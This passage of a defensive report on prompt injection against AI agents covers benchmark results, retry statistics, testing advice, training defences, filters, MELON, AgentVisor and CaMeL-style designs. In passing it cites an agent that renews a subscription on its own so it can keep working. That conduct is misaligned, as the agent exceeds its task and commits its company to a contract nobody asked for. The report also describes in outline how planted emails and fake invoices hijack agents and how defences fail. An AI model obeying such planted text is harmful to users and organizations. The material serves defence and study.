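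Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 both answered about 85% of the science questions correctly, but attacks succeeded 8.5% of the time against Gemini and 4.8% against Kimi. Among the Claude 4.5 models, however, attacks succeeded less often against the more capable ones, with rates of 0.5% for Opus, 1.0% for Sonnet and 1.3% for Haiku. Dziemian and colleagues conclude that a developer's training methods matter more than general capability. That fits the data, but the competition didn't separate the effect of training methods from that of the many other things a developer determines about a model.

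### The competition's limits

Participants had several advantages over ordinary attackers. They could read the whole conversation before writing their text, and they knew exactly which harmful action they needed to cause. A criminal who emails a stranger's assistant usually has to guess what the user will ask and which tools the assistant has. The organizers also asked vendors to switch off any filters that normally protect the models.

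In another way the participants were worse off, because the agent acted in response to only one user message and they couldn't mislead it gradually over a longer conversation. Participants also varied greatly in skill, and a few of them disproportionately influenced the results. The 0.5% for Opus 4.5 is an average that includes thousands of poor attempts, so it doesn't measure how often a good attack works.

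All but three of the models ran without extended reasoning, the mode in which a model works through a problem before it answers. The researchers compared both modes only on Kimi K2. The selected attacks succeeded 30% of the time when it reasoned and 35% when it didn't, but one model is too few to settle whether reasoning helps.

Dziemian and colleagues call their results an upper bound on how vulnerable agents are within a single turn. This is doubtful, because the rates exclude harmful actions that failed the prompt judge and include attempts by beginners. The models' ranking is more reliable than the percentages, since it stayed largely stable throughout the competition and broadly held when the researchers reran the attacks.

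### What happens when an attacker keeps trying

An attacker who fails can send another email. If the attempts are independent, the earlier formula for a false memory that can affect many requests applies here too. When each attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

At Opus 4.5's rate of 0.5%, an attacker who tries 100 times has about a 39% chance of succeeding at least once. At Gemini 2.5 Pro's rate of 8.5%, 20 attempts give the attacker about an 83% chance.

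Real attempts are not independent. In a different benchmark by Gray Swan, which used stronger attacks, 4.7% of single attempts against Opus 4.5 succeeded. According to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, the success rate rose to 33.6% with ten attempts and 63% with 100. The formula would give about 38% and 99%, which is close for ten attempts but far too high for 100.

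The likely reason is that some situations are much easier to attack than others. If there are S scenarios and pᵢ is the chance of success in scenario i, the average chance after k attempts is

(1/S) ∑ᵢ [1 − (1 − pᵢ)ᵏ]

The ∑ sign means adding up the terms for all the scenarios. This average is never higher than the result of putting the average p into the simple formula, and it is lower whenever p differs between scenarios and k is more than one.

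Suppose an agent resists every attack in half of its tasks and gives in to 1% of attempts in the other half. The average p is 0.5%, the same as for Opus 4.5 in the competition. After 100 attempts, the chance of at least one success is 32%, while the simple formula gives 39%. After 1,000 attempts, the chance is 50%, while the formula gives more than 99%. More attempts don't help the attacker in the tasks where the agent always resists.

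Attackers can also learn from failure, which makes later attempts more likely to succeed. In the competition, successes rose roughly in proportion to attempts, so participants as a group didn't improve much. For some models, however, the success rate jumped when someone found an attack that worked in many scenarios. Participants could read every response, so an attacker who can't see why an email failed will learn more slowly than they did.

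If a criminal sends the same email to 1,000 users of the same assistant, the results will tend to be alike because the same model processes the same text. With an average success rate of 0.5%, such attacks would average five victims, but any one of them may well get none or several hundred. An organization that gives every employee the same agent also risks having many of them compromised at once.

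### Fixed benchmarks, people and automated attackers

The cheapest way to test an agent is to run it on a benchmark, which is a fixed set of tasks and attacks. AgentDojo has 97 tasks and 629 attack cases, and InjecAgent has 1,054 cases. Both were published in 2024 and test agents that call tools, but neither covers coding or computer use. Because the cases stay the same, a developer can use them to compare two models or to check whether a change to an agent has made it worse.

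Their early scores describe old models facing old attacks. A good score today may mean only that a model has learned to recognize attacks from 2024, and developers can also train models on published cases. Dziemian and colleagues cite 2025 work by Nasr and colleagues in which adaptive attacks, which are adjusted to the particular defence, easily got past defences whose reported attack success rates were near zero.

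Even a recent benchmark can make a model look safer than it is. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 5, The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reported a 2.0% attack success rate on Gray Swan's benchmark after 15 attempts. In September 2026, Anthropic reported 4.8% for the same model and number of attempts, in results that included nine new scenarios and 670 new attacks. The new attacks probably explain much of the rise, though other test conditions may also have changed.

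Human testers can invent such attacks, but their work costs more, and because they choose what to try, two models may not receive equally good attacks. A laboratory can reduce this problem by giving professional testers a set of situations that it kept out of training. VentureBeat reports that Anthropic did this with 129 web environments for Claude Opus 4.8.

An automated attacker is a program that writes an attack, checks how the agent responds and revises the text, over and over. In one of its tests of browser agents, Anthropic allowed such a program 100 attempts in each environment. VentureBeat describes another method that runs for 200 attempts and uses reinforcement learning, in which the program is rewarded for success and gradually learns what works. These programs cost less than people for large numbers of attempts, but they may miss attacks that their designers didn't equip them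 to find.

The choice of method has a large effect. The table shows four results for Claude Opus 4.5, all without special protection against injections.

| Test | Attacks used | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Public competition | Every attempt, by participants of all skill levels | 0.5% |
| Rerun after the competition | Attacks that had beaten at least one model | 2.5% |
| Gray Swan benchmark | Single "very strong" attacks | 4.7% |
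| Anthropic's browser test | An adaptive program with 100 attempts per environment | 8.0% |

The highest rate is 16 times the lowest. The tests also differ in the agent's task and in what counts as success, so stronger attacks explain only part of the gap. If one company reports 0.5% and another reports 8%, a buyer may be seeing a difference in the tests rather than in the models.

### Results for models from 2026

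A system card is a developer's report on a new model's abilities and risks, published with the model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 contains results from an updated version of the competition's benchmark, which Gray Swan created with model developers, UK AISI and US CAISI. The updated benchmark has 37 scenarios and 1,804 attacks, which Gray Swan selected because they worked on several models. The table shows how often an attacker would succeed at least once within a given number of attempts.

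| Model | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.1% | 0.7% | 1.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.4% | 3.6% | 4.8% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.6% | 4.9% | 6.5% |

The best model from another company, Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash, had a rate of 9.2% after 15 attempts, and most of the others had rates between 24% and 53%. All of these models used extended reasoning, unlike most of those in the competition.

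Gray Swan ran the tests, but Anthropic decided which results to publish. It left out models that participants had attacked in recent competitions, because attacks written for a particular model tend to work better on that model. This was a sensible way to make the comparison fairer, but the models' protections still differed. The Claude models ran without defences designed for prompt injection but with classifiers that block dangerous requests, and Anthropic wasn't sure which safeguards the other companies' models had.

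The classifiers also complicate the result for Fable 5.1, because when one of them blocked a request, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered instead. This happened in 23% of all runs and about half of the coding runs. The substitution didn't make the result look better than it was, because attacks succeeded at nearly the same rate with both models, in one of 1,653 runs with Opus 4.8 and four of 5,471 with Fable 5.1. The overall success rate of 0.1% is based on only five successes, so a few more or fewer would change it considerably.

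The model's resistance also depended on the kind of work. After 15 attempts, attackers succeeded against Fable 5.1 in 4.1% of cases in computer use, 0.3% in coding and 0.0% with other tools. Earlier in the year, Claude Opus 4.6 had shown a similar but much larger difference. VentureBeat reports that all 200 attempts failed in a restricted coding environment. It also reports that 17.8% of single attempts succeeded in a graphical interface, and that the rate reached 78.6% by the 200th attempt. A company that uses a model both to write code and to operate a browser needs separate figures for each use.

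VentureBeat reports that an adaptive attacker succeeded in 7.03% of single attempts against Opus 4.8 in a coding environment. This doesn't prove that Opus 4.8 is weaker than the older Opus 4.6, because the two tests may have differed in difficulty.

Resistance to planted text also doesn't imply resistance to a dishonest user. Mythos 5.1 is the same model as Fable 5.1 with fewer restrictions. The model is Anthropic's best on the injection benchmark, but in Anthropic's behavioural tests, Mythos 5.1 accepted unverifiable claims of authorization somewhat more readily than the earlier Opus 5. The intruders who used pretexts exploited this weakness.

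To test for misuse by the model's own users, Anthropic gave it 61 malicious requests and 61 legitimate ones in Claude Code. The legitimate requests included ordinary security work. Anthropic ran each request ten times without the extra safeguards it uses in its products. Mythos 5.1 refused 90.3% of the malicious requests and helped with 98.4% of the legitimate ones, while Opus 5 refused 83.6% and helped with 99.7%. As with injection tests, a refusal rate is informative only alongside a measure of how much legitimate work the model still does.

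### Testing an organization's own agents

A developer's figures can help an organization choose a model, but they don't cover the organization's own system prompt, tools, permissions and data. The organization should test the complete agent as its employees use it.

Prompt injection testing can start with two lists. One contains every place where an outsider could put text that the agent reads, such as emails, support tickets, shared documents and tool descriptions. The other contains the actions that would do serious harm, such as sending out customer data, changing a payment or running code. Each plausible pairing of a place with an action is a scenario, so six places and five actions give up to 30 scenarios.

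The tests should run on a copy of the system with invented data and accounts. Software can intercept the harmful action just before it happens, as Mayoral-Vilches and Rynning did with the command that would have taken over a tester's computer. Several kinds of test are easy to forget:

- **False statements without commands.** One example is an invented approval.
- **Effects in later sessions.** A test that ends with the first answer won't reveal a false memory that the agent uses the following week.
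- **The agent with and without its filters.** The complete system shows the current risk, and the model alone shows what would happen if an attack got past the filters.
- **The organization's own monitoring.** Staff should find out whether an attack triggered an alarm and whether the logs contain enough to trace its cause.

The organization should run each attack several times, because one that fails today may work tomorrow on the same model. It should also test the agent on its normal work to check whether a new safeguard has made the agent useless.

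An organization should repeat the tests whenever it changes the model, system prompt, tools or permissions, or connects a new source of text. Models change often. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reviewed the successor to Fable 5.1 ten weeks after Anthropic published the card for 5.1. Attackers also learn new methods, so even a system that hasn't changed needs retesting. Dziemian and colleagues plan to update their benchmark every quarter, which is a reasonable interval for retesting an agent with access to important data. Repeating some old attacks in each round lets testers compare results over time, and adding new ones shows whether the agent also resists attacks its developers didn't already know.

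Passing a prompt injection test doesn't prove that an agent is safe. If attacks succeed 0.5% of the time, a test with 100 independent attempts has a 61% chance of finding no successful attack. Testers would need about 600 independent attempts to have a 95% chance of finding at least one. Hundreds of slight variations on one text would not be enough, because they are likely to fail or succeed together.

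The number of different scenarios matters as well. The Decoder reports that attacks on Opus 5 as a browser agent in Anthropic's own software failed in all 129 test scenarios. If a share q of all possible scenarios is vulnerable, the chance that n randomly chosen ones include none of them is

(1 − q)ⁿ

An agent with weaknesses in 2.3% of situations, or about one in 43, still has a 5% chance of passing all 129 scenarios. Anthropic's result is therefore compatible with that rate, even if the scenarios are a fair sample of what the agent will meet. For an organization whose agent passes 30 scenarios, the corresponding rate is nearly one in ten.

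## Training and filters that resist prompt injection

Developers also train the model to resist the attacks that testers find, and they put filters around it to catch some of the attacks that still work.

The easiest defence is to warn the model in the prompt not to obey instructions in outside material, but this helps little. In *SecAlign*, Chen, Chaudhuri and colleagues (2024) tested two such warnings on a Llama 3 model with eight billion parameters. The success rate of the best hand-written attack fell from 51% to 38% with one warning and 35% with the other. On an older Llama model, both warnings made the attacks slightly more successful.

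### Teaching a model to rank its sources

The usual ranking, called the instruction hierarchy, puts the system prompt above the user and the user above tool results. Wallace, Xiao and colleagues at OpenAI proposed it in *The Instruction Hierarchy* (2024) and taught it to GPT-3.5 Turbo with three kinds of examples.

1. **Instructions that agree.** A model wrote requests with several parts, such as a 20-line poem in Spanish. The researchers put the parts at different levels, for example the poem in the system message and the Spanish in the user's message. They trained GPT-3.5 Turbo to answer as if the whole request had come from the system message.
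2. **Instructions that conflict.** The researchers added a lower-level instruction that broke a higher-level rule. They trained the model to give the answer it would have given without that instruction, or to refuse if it couldn't sensibly continue.
3. **Planted text.** A second model learned to write injections into search results and earned a reward whenever it misled the first. The researchers then trained GPT-3.5 Turbo to answer as if the injection were not there.

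Resistance improved by up to 63% on the main tests and by up to 34% on kinds of attack that the researchers had left out of the training, including injections through tools other than a browser. The trained model refused more harmless requests in two tests where those requests resembled attacks.

For simplicity, the researchers assumed that a model should never follow an instruction it finds on a web page or in a tool result. This rule makes an agent safer but prevents it from working through a to-do list, even when its user asks it to.

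OpenAI's more recent version of the hierarchy adds a level for the developer, between system and user. Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, state it as an exact rule. Let B₀ be the set of all possible responses and Cᵢ the set that satisfies the instructions of role i, counting down from the highest. Then

Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁ ∩ Cᵢ if at least one response is in both sets, and otherwise Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁

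Each role's instructions narrow the set of acceptable responses, and the model ignores any instruction that would leave none. If the developer allows only "yes" or "no" and the user asks for a poem, the model ignores the user's request.

Read literally, this rule lets some injections through. Suppose a user asks for a summary of his mail, and an attacker plants an instruction to forward it too. The assistant can do both, so the instructions don't conflict and the rule permits the forwarding. Siu and colleagues' definition of prompt injection handles this case better, because it depends on whether the action serves the user's task.

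### Training on pairs of answers

Chen and colleagues argue that training a model only on good answers is not enough, because it can produce so many different answers that making one more likely has little effect on the probability of a particular bad one. Their method, SecAlign, therefore trains the model on pairs of answers, one that resists the attack and one that follows the attacker's instructions. They build each pair from an ordinary set of training examples.

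1. They take an example with an instruction and some data. The instruction might ask for a Python function, and the data might say that the function should determine whether a number is prime.
2. They take an instruction from another example, such as a question about whether dinosaurs exist, and add it to the end of the data.
3. The resistant answer, y₊, is the Python function. The obedient answer, y₋, is that dinosaurs are extinct.

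Both answers are already in the training set, so nobody has to write or rate anything. The training raises the probability of the resistant answer relative to that of the obedient one, and compares both with their probabilities before the training began. If x is the whole input, the training minimizes

L = −log σ( β log [p(y₊|x) / p₀(y₊|x)] − β log [p(y₋|x) / p₀(y₋|x)] )

- p is the probability according to the model in training.
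- p₀ is the probability according to an unchanged copy of the starting model.
- σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ), which turns any number into one between 0 and 1.
- β controls how closely the model stays to the copy. Chen and colleagues set it to 0.1.

At the start, the two models are identical, so both logarithms are zero and L is about 0.69. If the resistant answer becomes twice as likely and the obedient one 1,000 times less likely, L falls to about 0.38.

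The strongest attacks in the study came from programs that had full access to the model and searched for effective text. They succeeded 89% of the time against one undefended model and 97% against another. Training on good answers alone lowered these rates to 27% and 45%, and SecAlign lowered them to 1% and 8%. The two models' general answers did not get worse, but two other models that Chen and colleagues trained lost two to three points on a knowledge test.

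SecAlign also made the model better at treating commands as text. When a user asked it to rewrite a wordy sentence that was itself a command, the trained model did so in 52% of 50 cases, compared with 16% for the original model.

The method has limits that matter for agents. The software must clearly mark which text is the instruction and which is data. Chen and colleagues tested only tasks with a single legitimate instruction. The injected instructions in training were unrelated to the user's request, whereas real attacks often resemble the agent's normal work. This difference may be one reason a larger SecAlign model did so badly on Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian's emails. *May I have your Attention?* (2025) later reported attacks that broke defences of this type.

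### What the laboratories do now

OpenAI now trains models against attackers that adapt during training. In Guo and colleagues' method, each task has a simple high-priority rule, a blank for a lower-priority message and a short program that checks whether the answer obeys the rule. An attacker model fills the blank, tries the message on the current version of the model being trained, and revises it within a fixed number of attempts. The model being trained then answers several times, and training reinforces the answers that obeyed the rule. As the model improves, the attacker has to find harder messages.

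OpenAI's *Improving instruction hierarchy in frontier LLMs* (2026) uses simple tasks because a model may fail a complicated one through lack of ability, rather than by obeying the wrong person. A program grades the answers because a model grading them can make mistakes. A model can also get high scores by refusing everything, so Guo and colleagues included harmless requests that look forbidden and counted a refusal as a failure. Without these requests, the model's average helpfulness score fell from 77.3% to 61.3%.

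The training raised GPT-5-Mini's average score from 84.1% to 94.1% across 16 tests of conflicting instructions. On OpenAI's own fixed set of prompt injections, it raised the score from 44% to 100%. But 127 paid attackers who could revise their messages still succeeded in 11.7% of tasks, down from 36.2%. When a second copy of the model checked the answers, they succeeded in 7.1%. These tasks involved breaking simple rules rather than hijacking an agent, so the figures can't be compared directly with the 100% score. The training also modestly reduced how often GPT-5-Mini's answers beat those of OpenAI's older o1 model, from 71% to 66%.

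OpenAI used reinforcement learning to train an attacker model to find injections that lead its Atlas browser agent to take harmful actions over many steps. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) says this attacker can try an injection in a simulator and read the agent's full reasoning, which outsiders can't do. In one test, it wrote an email that got the agent to send the user's resignation to his chief executive, when the user had only asked for an out-of-office reply. OpenAI then trained a new version of the agent on such attacks and gave it to all Atlas users. It didn't publish the attacks' success rates before and after the update, so outsiders can't tell how much the update helped.

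In Anthropic's adaptive browser test, its first safeguards lowered the attack success rate for Claude Opus 4.5 only from 8.0% to 7.6%, but improved ones lowered it to 1.4%. The improved safeguards stopped 80% to 86% of otherwise successful attacks on all four Claude models tested. Newer models have also become more resistant without these safeguards. In the Gray Swan test, the attack success rate was 2.0% for Opus 5, compared with 5.5% for Opus 4.8 according to The Decoder, though these results don't separate the effect of training from other changes to the model.

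Researchers are also extending the hierarchy to more levels. *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) uses preference training to enforce five levels and treats violations near the top as more serious.

*When Context Gets Root* (2026) points out that training a model to trust privileged role labels makes it give more weight to any text that carries them. So if an agent's software copies a poisoned memory into the system prompt, better training could make the attack more effective.

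### Filters and false alarms

Most filters are classifiers like the detectors that Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian tested, and they score each document before the agent acts on it. The filter flags any document that scores above a threshold the operator sets. A lower threshold catches more attacks but also flags more harmless documents.

Suppose that one document in 1,000 is malicious, and that the filter catches 95% of malicious documents and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones. Out of 100,000 documents:

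- 100 are malicious, and the filter catches 95 of them.
- 99,900 are harmless, and the filter flags 999 of them.

The filter raises 1,094 alerts, of which 999, or about 91%, are false. In general, with the same symbols as for Check Point's detections (here π = 0.1%, s = 95% and f = 1%),

share of alerts that are real = πs / (πs + (1 − π)f)

The share of alerts that are real depends heavily on how rare attacks are. If one document in 100 were malicious, about half of the alerts would be real, but at one in 10,000, fewer than 1% would be. If one document in 1,000 were malicious, half of the alerts would be real only if the filter flagged about one in 1,000 harmless documents, a tenth of the rate in the example. The operator could reach that rate by raising the threshold, but the filter would then miss more attacks.

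An employee who spent two minutes on each of the 1,094 alerts would need about 36 hours to review them all and would find 95 attacks. After hundreds of false alerts, he may also stop reading them carefully. If the software instead stopped the agent automatically at each alert, an agent that reads 20 harmless documents for a task would have about an 18% chance that a false alert would interrupt it (1 − 0.99²⁰), assuming that the errors are independent.

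In *MELON*, Zhu, Yang and colleagues (2025) tested injection detectors on the AgentDojo benchmark. A small classifier designed to detect injections raised a false alarm in 61.86% of the tasks that contained no attack. GPT-4o, used as a detector, raised none but missed at least a fifth of the injections. Because the benchmark has so few tasks, GPT-4o's true false-alarm rate could still be about 3%.

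### Running the agent again without the user's request

Zhu and colleagues' defence, MELON, examines the agent's actions rather than the wording of the text it reads. Normally, an agent's next action depends on what its user asked for. After a successful injection, the action depends mainly on the planted text, so the agent would probably take the same action even if the user had asked for something else.

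MELON therefore runs the model twice at each step. The second run uses the same tool results but replaces the user's request with a neutral one to summarize those results and carry out any instructions in them. If both runs produce similar tool calls, MELON stops the agent before it acts. For example, if the mailbox assistant has read an email that tells it to forward messages, both runs would call the forwarding tool, and MELON would detect the match. With harmless emails, the first run might open the next message, but the second would produce only a summary.

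The agent may finish part of the user's task before it turns to the attacker's, so MELON compares each tool call with all the calls that the second run has made so far. To compare two calls, c and h, it converts a description of each into a list of numbers, φ(c) and φ(h), and calculates

similarity = φ(c) · φ(h) / (|φ(c)| |φ(h)|)

A value above 0.8 counts as a match. For emails, MELON compares only the recipients, because two versions of the same attack may word the message differently.

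The table shows Zhu and colleagues' results for an agent built on GPT-4o. The figures for attacks are averages over four hand-written types.

| Defence | Tasks completed, no attack | Tasks completed, under attack | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80.4% | 69.1% | 16.1% |
| Repeating the user's request | 83.5% | 77.9% | 9.2% |
| Small classifier | 38.1% | 21.3% | 2.6% |
| GPT-4o as a detector | 81.4% | 20.8% | 1.3% |
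| MELON | 68.0% | 58.8% | 0.24% |
| MELON and repeating the request | 76.3% | 68.7% | 0.32% |

MELON roughly doubles the cost of using the model. Zhu and colleagues emphasize that it lets the agent keep working under attack, while a detector stops the agent. But if attacks are rare, performance on ordinary tasks matters much more, and GPT-4o as a detector did better on those. Continuing to work does matter if an outsider could repeatedly halt a company's agent by sending it suspicious text. MELON's effect on ordinary tasks may also be smaller than the table suggests. When Ying and colleagues tested it on AgentDojo, the share of ordinary tasks completed fell only from 85.0% to 82.5%.

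MELON raised nine false alarms in the 97 ordinary tasks. In all nine, the user had asked the agent to carry out instructions from an outside source, such as a to-do list on a website. Zhu and colleagues regard these tasks as real security risks. They are right that such tasks are risky, but the user authorized them, and MELON can't distinguish a harmless list from a malicious one.

The defence also misses attacks that don't need a tool call. Of 66 attacks that got past it, 48 achieved their goal through the agent's answer, for example by persuading the user to make an expensive purchase. It might also miss a false statement, such as an email that only claims the department head has approved a refund, because the second run may find no instruction to carry out and the defence would then have nothing to match.

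The paper's full title calls the defence "provable", but the proof has a narrow scope. It covers a version that uses n different neutral requests and averages their similarity scores. If the average for attacks is expected to be μ and the threshold is θ, the probability of missing an attack is at most

exp(−2n(μ − θ)²)

With 100 neutral requests, μ = 0.7 and θ = 0.5, this is about 0.03%. The formula applies only when μ is above θ. If an attacker finds text that puts μ below θ, adding more neutral requests makes a miss more likely. Running the model 100 extra times at each step would also take far too much compute for most uses.

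### Checking each proposed action

AgentVisor, which Ying and colleagues published in April 2026, uses a second model to check every tool call before the software carries it out. The checking model receives the system prompt, the user's request and a brief record of earlier steps, but not the emails or web pages themselves, so planted text can't address it directly. It asks three questions:

1. Is this tool appropriate for the agent's role?
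2. Does the call serve what the user asked for?
3. Do the details, such as the recipient of an email, match the user's request and the earlier steps?

If any answer is no, the agent receives an explanation and gets one chance to correct the call. Under indirect injection, the agent completed 66.67% of its tasks when it could correct bad calls, compared with 13.33% when the software only blocked them. But the software carries out the corrected call without checking it again, which seems an unnecessary risk when the first attempt has just failed a check.

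Ying and colleagues report an overall attack success rate of 0.65% with the defence. The most effective indirect attack on a GPT-4o agent succeeded 45.14% of the time without the defence and 0.69% with it. The defence reduced usefulness by a reported 1.45%, the average of a 2.9-point drop in the direct-injection tests and no drop in the indirect ones. With the defence, tasks took about 1.4 times as long when there was no attack and 1.7 to 2.3 times as long under attack.

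Most of the attacks were standard and hand-written. Ying and colleagues also tried attacks aimed at the checking model, and none succeeded, but they didn't use a program that searches for weaknesses over many attempts. The three questions wouldn't expose a false refund approval, because the tool, the purpose and the recipient may all fit the user's request.

### A lower probability, not a guarantee

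The best reason to use these defences is that an organization doesn't have to redesign its agents. It gets the benefit of a developer's training by choosing the model, and it can add a filter or a checking model to an existing product. These defences can also reduce risk a lot. If an agent received one planted email a day and attacks succeeded at the rates Anthropic measured for Opus 4.5, the improved safeguards would cut successful attacks from about 29 a year to five.

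Five successful attacks may be acceptable if the worst they can do is produce a misleading summary, but not if each one could send out the customer database. None of these defences rules out a particular action the way a parameterised query does for a database. Ying and colleagues' checks, like most filters, also depend on a model's judgement, a weakness that Jha et al. found in most of the defences they surveyed.

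Adding a filter to a model trained to resist injection helps, but often less than multiplying their failure rates suggests. Their failures probably aren't independent, because an injection that reads like ordinary business mail is harder for both to recognize. If the failures were independent, a model fooled by 2% of attacks and a filter that misses 10% would together let 0.2% through. If the filter instead missed half of the attacks that fool the model, 1% would get through.

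Extra safeguards can do harm. Guo and colleagues found that several simple ones helped the original GPT-5-Mini, but some made the trained version less resistant and less capable. However, the second-model check, which did little against fixed attacks, slowed down an attacker that learned from its failures. An organization therefore has to test the combination of defenses it uses against attacks that adapt to them, and decide what the agent may do on the assumption that some attacks will succeed.

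## Limiting what a deceived agent can do

An organization's expected loss from attacks is the number that succeed multiplied by the average damage from each. Training and filters reduce the number but don't bring it to zero. The organization has more control over the damage, because it decides what the agent can reach.

Suppose a company's agent reads suppliers' emails and pays their invoices. A fraudster posing as a regular supplier emails it a plausible invoice, claims to have changed banks, and gives the details of an account the fraudster controls. The email contains no commands, and paying invoices is the agent's job, so a filter or a well-trained model may find nothing wrong.

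### Fewer privileges and shorter-lived credentials

Under the principle of least privilege, a program gets only the access that its task requires. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written by six cyber agencies from five countries, applies this principle to AI agents. It gives the hypothetical example of a procurement agent with broad access to finance systems, email and contracts, whose permissions nobody has reviewed since its launch. An attacker who compromises a minor tool connected to the agent gains all of that access. The attacker can then change contracts and approve payments, and the logs look normal because a trusted agent took every action.

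The invoice agent needs access to only one mailbox and read-only access to supplier records. Its payment tool can accept a supplier's name and an invoice number and look up the bank account itself, so the agent can't pay a fraudster even if it believes his email.

Spending limits are not enough on their own. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) describes an invoice agent that notices a software subscription is about to lapse and tries to renew it so that the agent can keep working. The vendor and the amount may be within the agent's limits, but the renewal would commit the company to a contract that nobody asked for. OpenAI therefore recommends tying an agent's authority to its assigned task and requiring separate approval for new commitments.

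Credentials should be limited too. OpenAI recommends keeping them outside the model's context so that planted text can't get the model to reveal them. The six agencies recommend replacing permanent passwords and keys with ones that expire when the job is done. If the API keys stolen by the hacktivist had expired within an hour, he would have had to keep stealing new ones to continue for a month. Expiry doesn't help when the agent itself misuses a valid credential during its task.

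Running an agent's code in a sandbox, a closed environment with only the files and network connections that the task needs, limits the damage the code can do. Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, point out that even a standard command for finding files can run code on them, so an agent should get a tool that only searches. A short list of approved destinations makes it harder to send stolen data out, although the EchoLeak attack got past such a list.

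A company can also divide the work so that no single agent can both read emails and make payments. This protects the company only if the agent that reads emails can't pass the attacker's text to the paying agent as an instruction.

### Six design patterns

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues start from the principle that once an agent has taken in untrusted text, that text must not be able to trigger any harmful action. They doubt that a general-purpose agent built on current models can meet this standard reliably, so each of their six patterns makes the agent somewhat less flexible.

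- **Action selector.** The model translates the user's request into one of a fixed set of actions and never receives the results, so planted text in the results can't affect it.
- **Plan then execute.** The model lists its tool calls before it reads any outside material. If a user asks it to email today's schedule to his boss, planted text in the calendar can change the message but not add another recipient.
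- **Map-reduce.** A separate model without tools reads each document and returns a restricted answer, such as whether the document is an invoice. Software or another model then combines the answers. A malicious document can misrepresent itself but can't affect how the others are handled.
- **Dual LLM.** One model plans and uses tools but never receives untrusted text, and another reads untrusted text but has no tools.
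- **Code then execute.** The model turns the user's request into a complete program, which then calls the tools and any models needed to read untrusted text.
- **Context minimization.** The software removes the user's request from the context before the model writes its final answer. This protects a car dealer's chatbot from a customer who tries to talk it into a discount, but it doesn't help against a supplier's email.

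The safety of a fixed plan depends on the tools it includes. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues give the example of an agent that has committed only to finding and moving files. Planted text could still lead it to find sensitive files and move them to a public drive.

### Two models instead of one

The dual-LLM pattern comes from Willison (2023), in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*. He calls the planning model "privileged" and the reading model "quarantined". An ordinary program, the controller, passes work between them. To summarize an email, they proceed as follows:

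1. The privileged model receives the user's request and asks for the latest email. The controller fetches the email, stores it under a label such as $VAR1 and gives the privileged model only the label.
2. The privileged model asks for a summary of $VAR1. The controller gives the email to the quarantined model and stores the summary as $VAR2.
3. The privileged model asks the controller to show $VAR2 to the user.

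The privileged model never receives any text from the email or the summary. Willison makes an exception for answers that software can check against a fixed list, such as a category name. He called his solution "pretty bad" because it makes assistants harder to build and less pleasant to use. The quarantined model can still produce a summary that deceives the user.

The pattern doesn't stop the invoice fraud. The quarantined model extracts the fraudster's account number, the controller stores it under a label, and the privileged model issues a payment instruction using that label. The money goes to the fraudster even though every step follows the plan.

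### How CaMeL tracks where values came from

Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind identified this flaw in 2025 and developed CaMeL to fix it. Willison (2025) describes their example in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*. A user asks an assistant to send Bob a document and says that Bob's address is in the meeting notes. An attacker who can alter the notes can substitute his own address.

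CaMeL's privileged model turns the user's request into a program in a restricted form of Python. A custom interpreter runs the program and tags every value with where it came from and who may read it. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks the tags against security policies. For example, if the recipient's address for an email came from an untrusted source, the interpreter can refuse to send the email or ask the user whether to send it.

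The tags have to survive every calculation. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, an extension of CaMeL, rank sources from most to least trusted: fixed values in the program, the user, outside tools, and the quarantined model. If the program computes z from x₁ to xₖ, then

source(z) = max(source(x₁), …, source(xₖ))

where the maximum is the least trusted source. An account number from an email therefore stays untrusted however often the program copies or reformats it. One of their sample rules reads

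AG(send money ⇒ ¬(recipient tainted ∨ amount tainted))

AG means "at every point on every possible path through the program", and a tainted value is one from an untrusted source. The rule forbids any payment whose recipient or amount is tainted.

This rule would stop the fraud but also nearly every honest invoice, because the amount normally comes from the supplier's email. The company could instead take the account from its supplier record and the amount from its purchase order. But if the program finds the order using a number from the email, the formula marks the result as untrusted too, so somebody has to write an exception for that lookup. According to the passage Willison quotes from the CaMeL paper, writing and maintaining such policies is one of the system's main burdens.

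CaMeL checks its policies while the program runs. CaMeLoT checks some of them beforehand, so it can reject an unsafe program and ask the model to repair it before any tool runs. It can also enforce the order of steps, for example by requiring confirmation before anyone changes a supplier's bank details. Checks that depend on actual values, such as a particular account number, must still happen while the program runs.

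### What CaMeL guarantees

According to *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026), the core guarantee is that the agent makes only tool calls on a path in a program. That program is written from the user's request and other trusted information, so untrusted text can't add a path.

Untrusted text can still influence which existing path the program takes. If the program updates a supplier's record whenever an email reports new bank details, a fraudster's email will trigger that update. It can also change the values passed to tools, unless a policy forbids this. Tool descriptions count as trusted information, so the guarantee does not cover the poisoned descriptions that Invariant Labs demonstrated. The guarantee also does not ensure that a summary is accurate.

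Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, prove that in a formal model of such agents, changes to untrusted data can't affect any value that the system labels as trusted. In their email example, this protects the subject and body but not the recipient, which came from untrusted data. They also found that CaMeL's current interpreter doesn't fully provide this guarantee, because it can miss some indirect dependencies and leave a trusted label on a value that an untrusted condition helped determine.

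Peters-Gill and colleagues, one of whom helped develop CaMeL, tested it in teams of agents, where a coordinating agent gives tasks to specialized ones. The researchers used no security policies, so the tests cover only CaMeL's core guarantee. The table shows attack success rates on their version of AgentDojo, with 949 attack cases per model.

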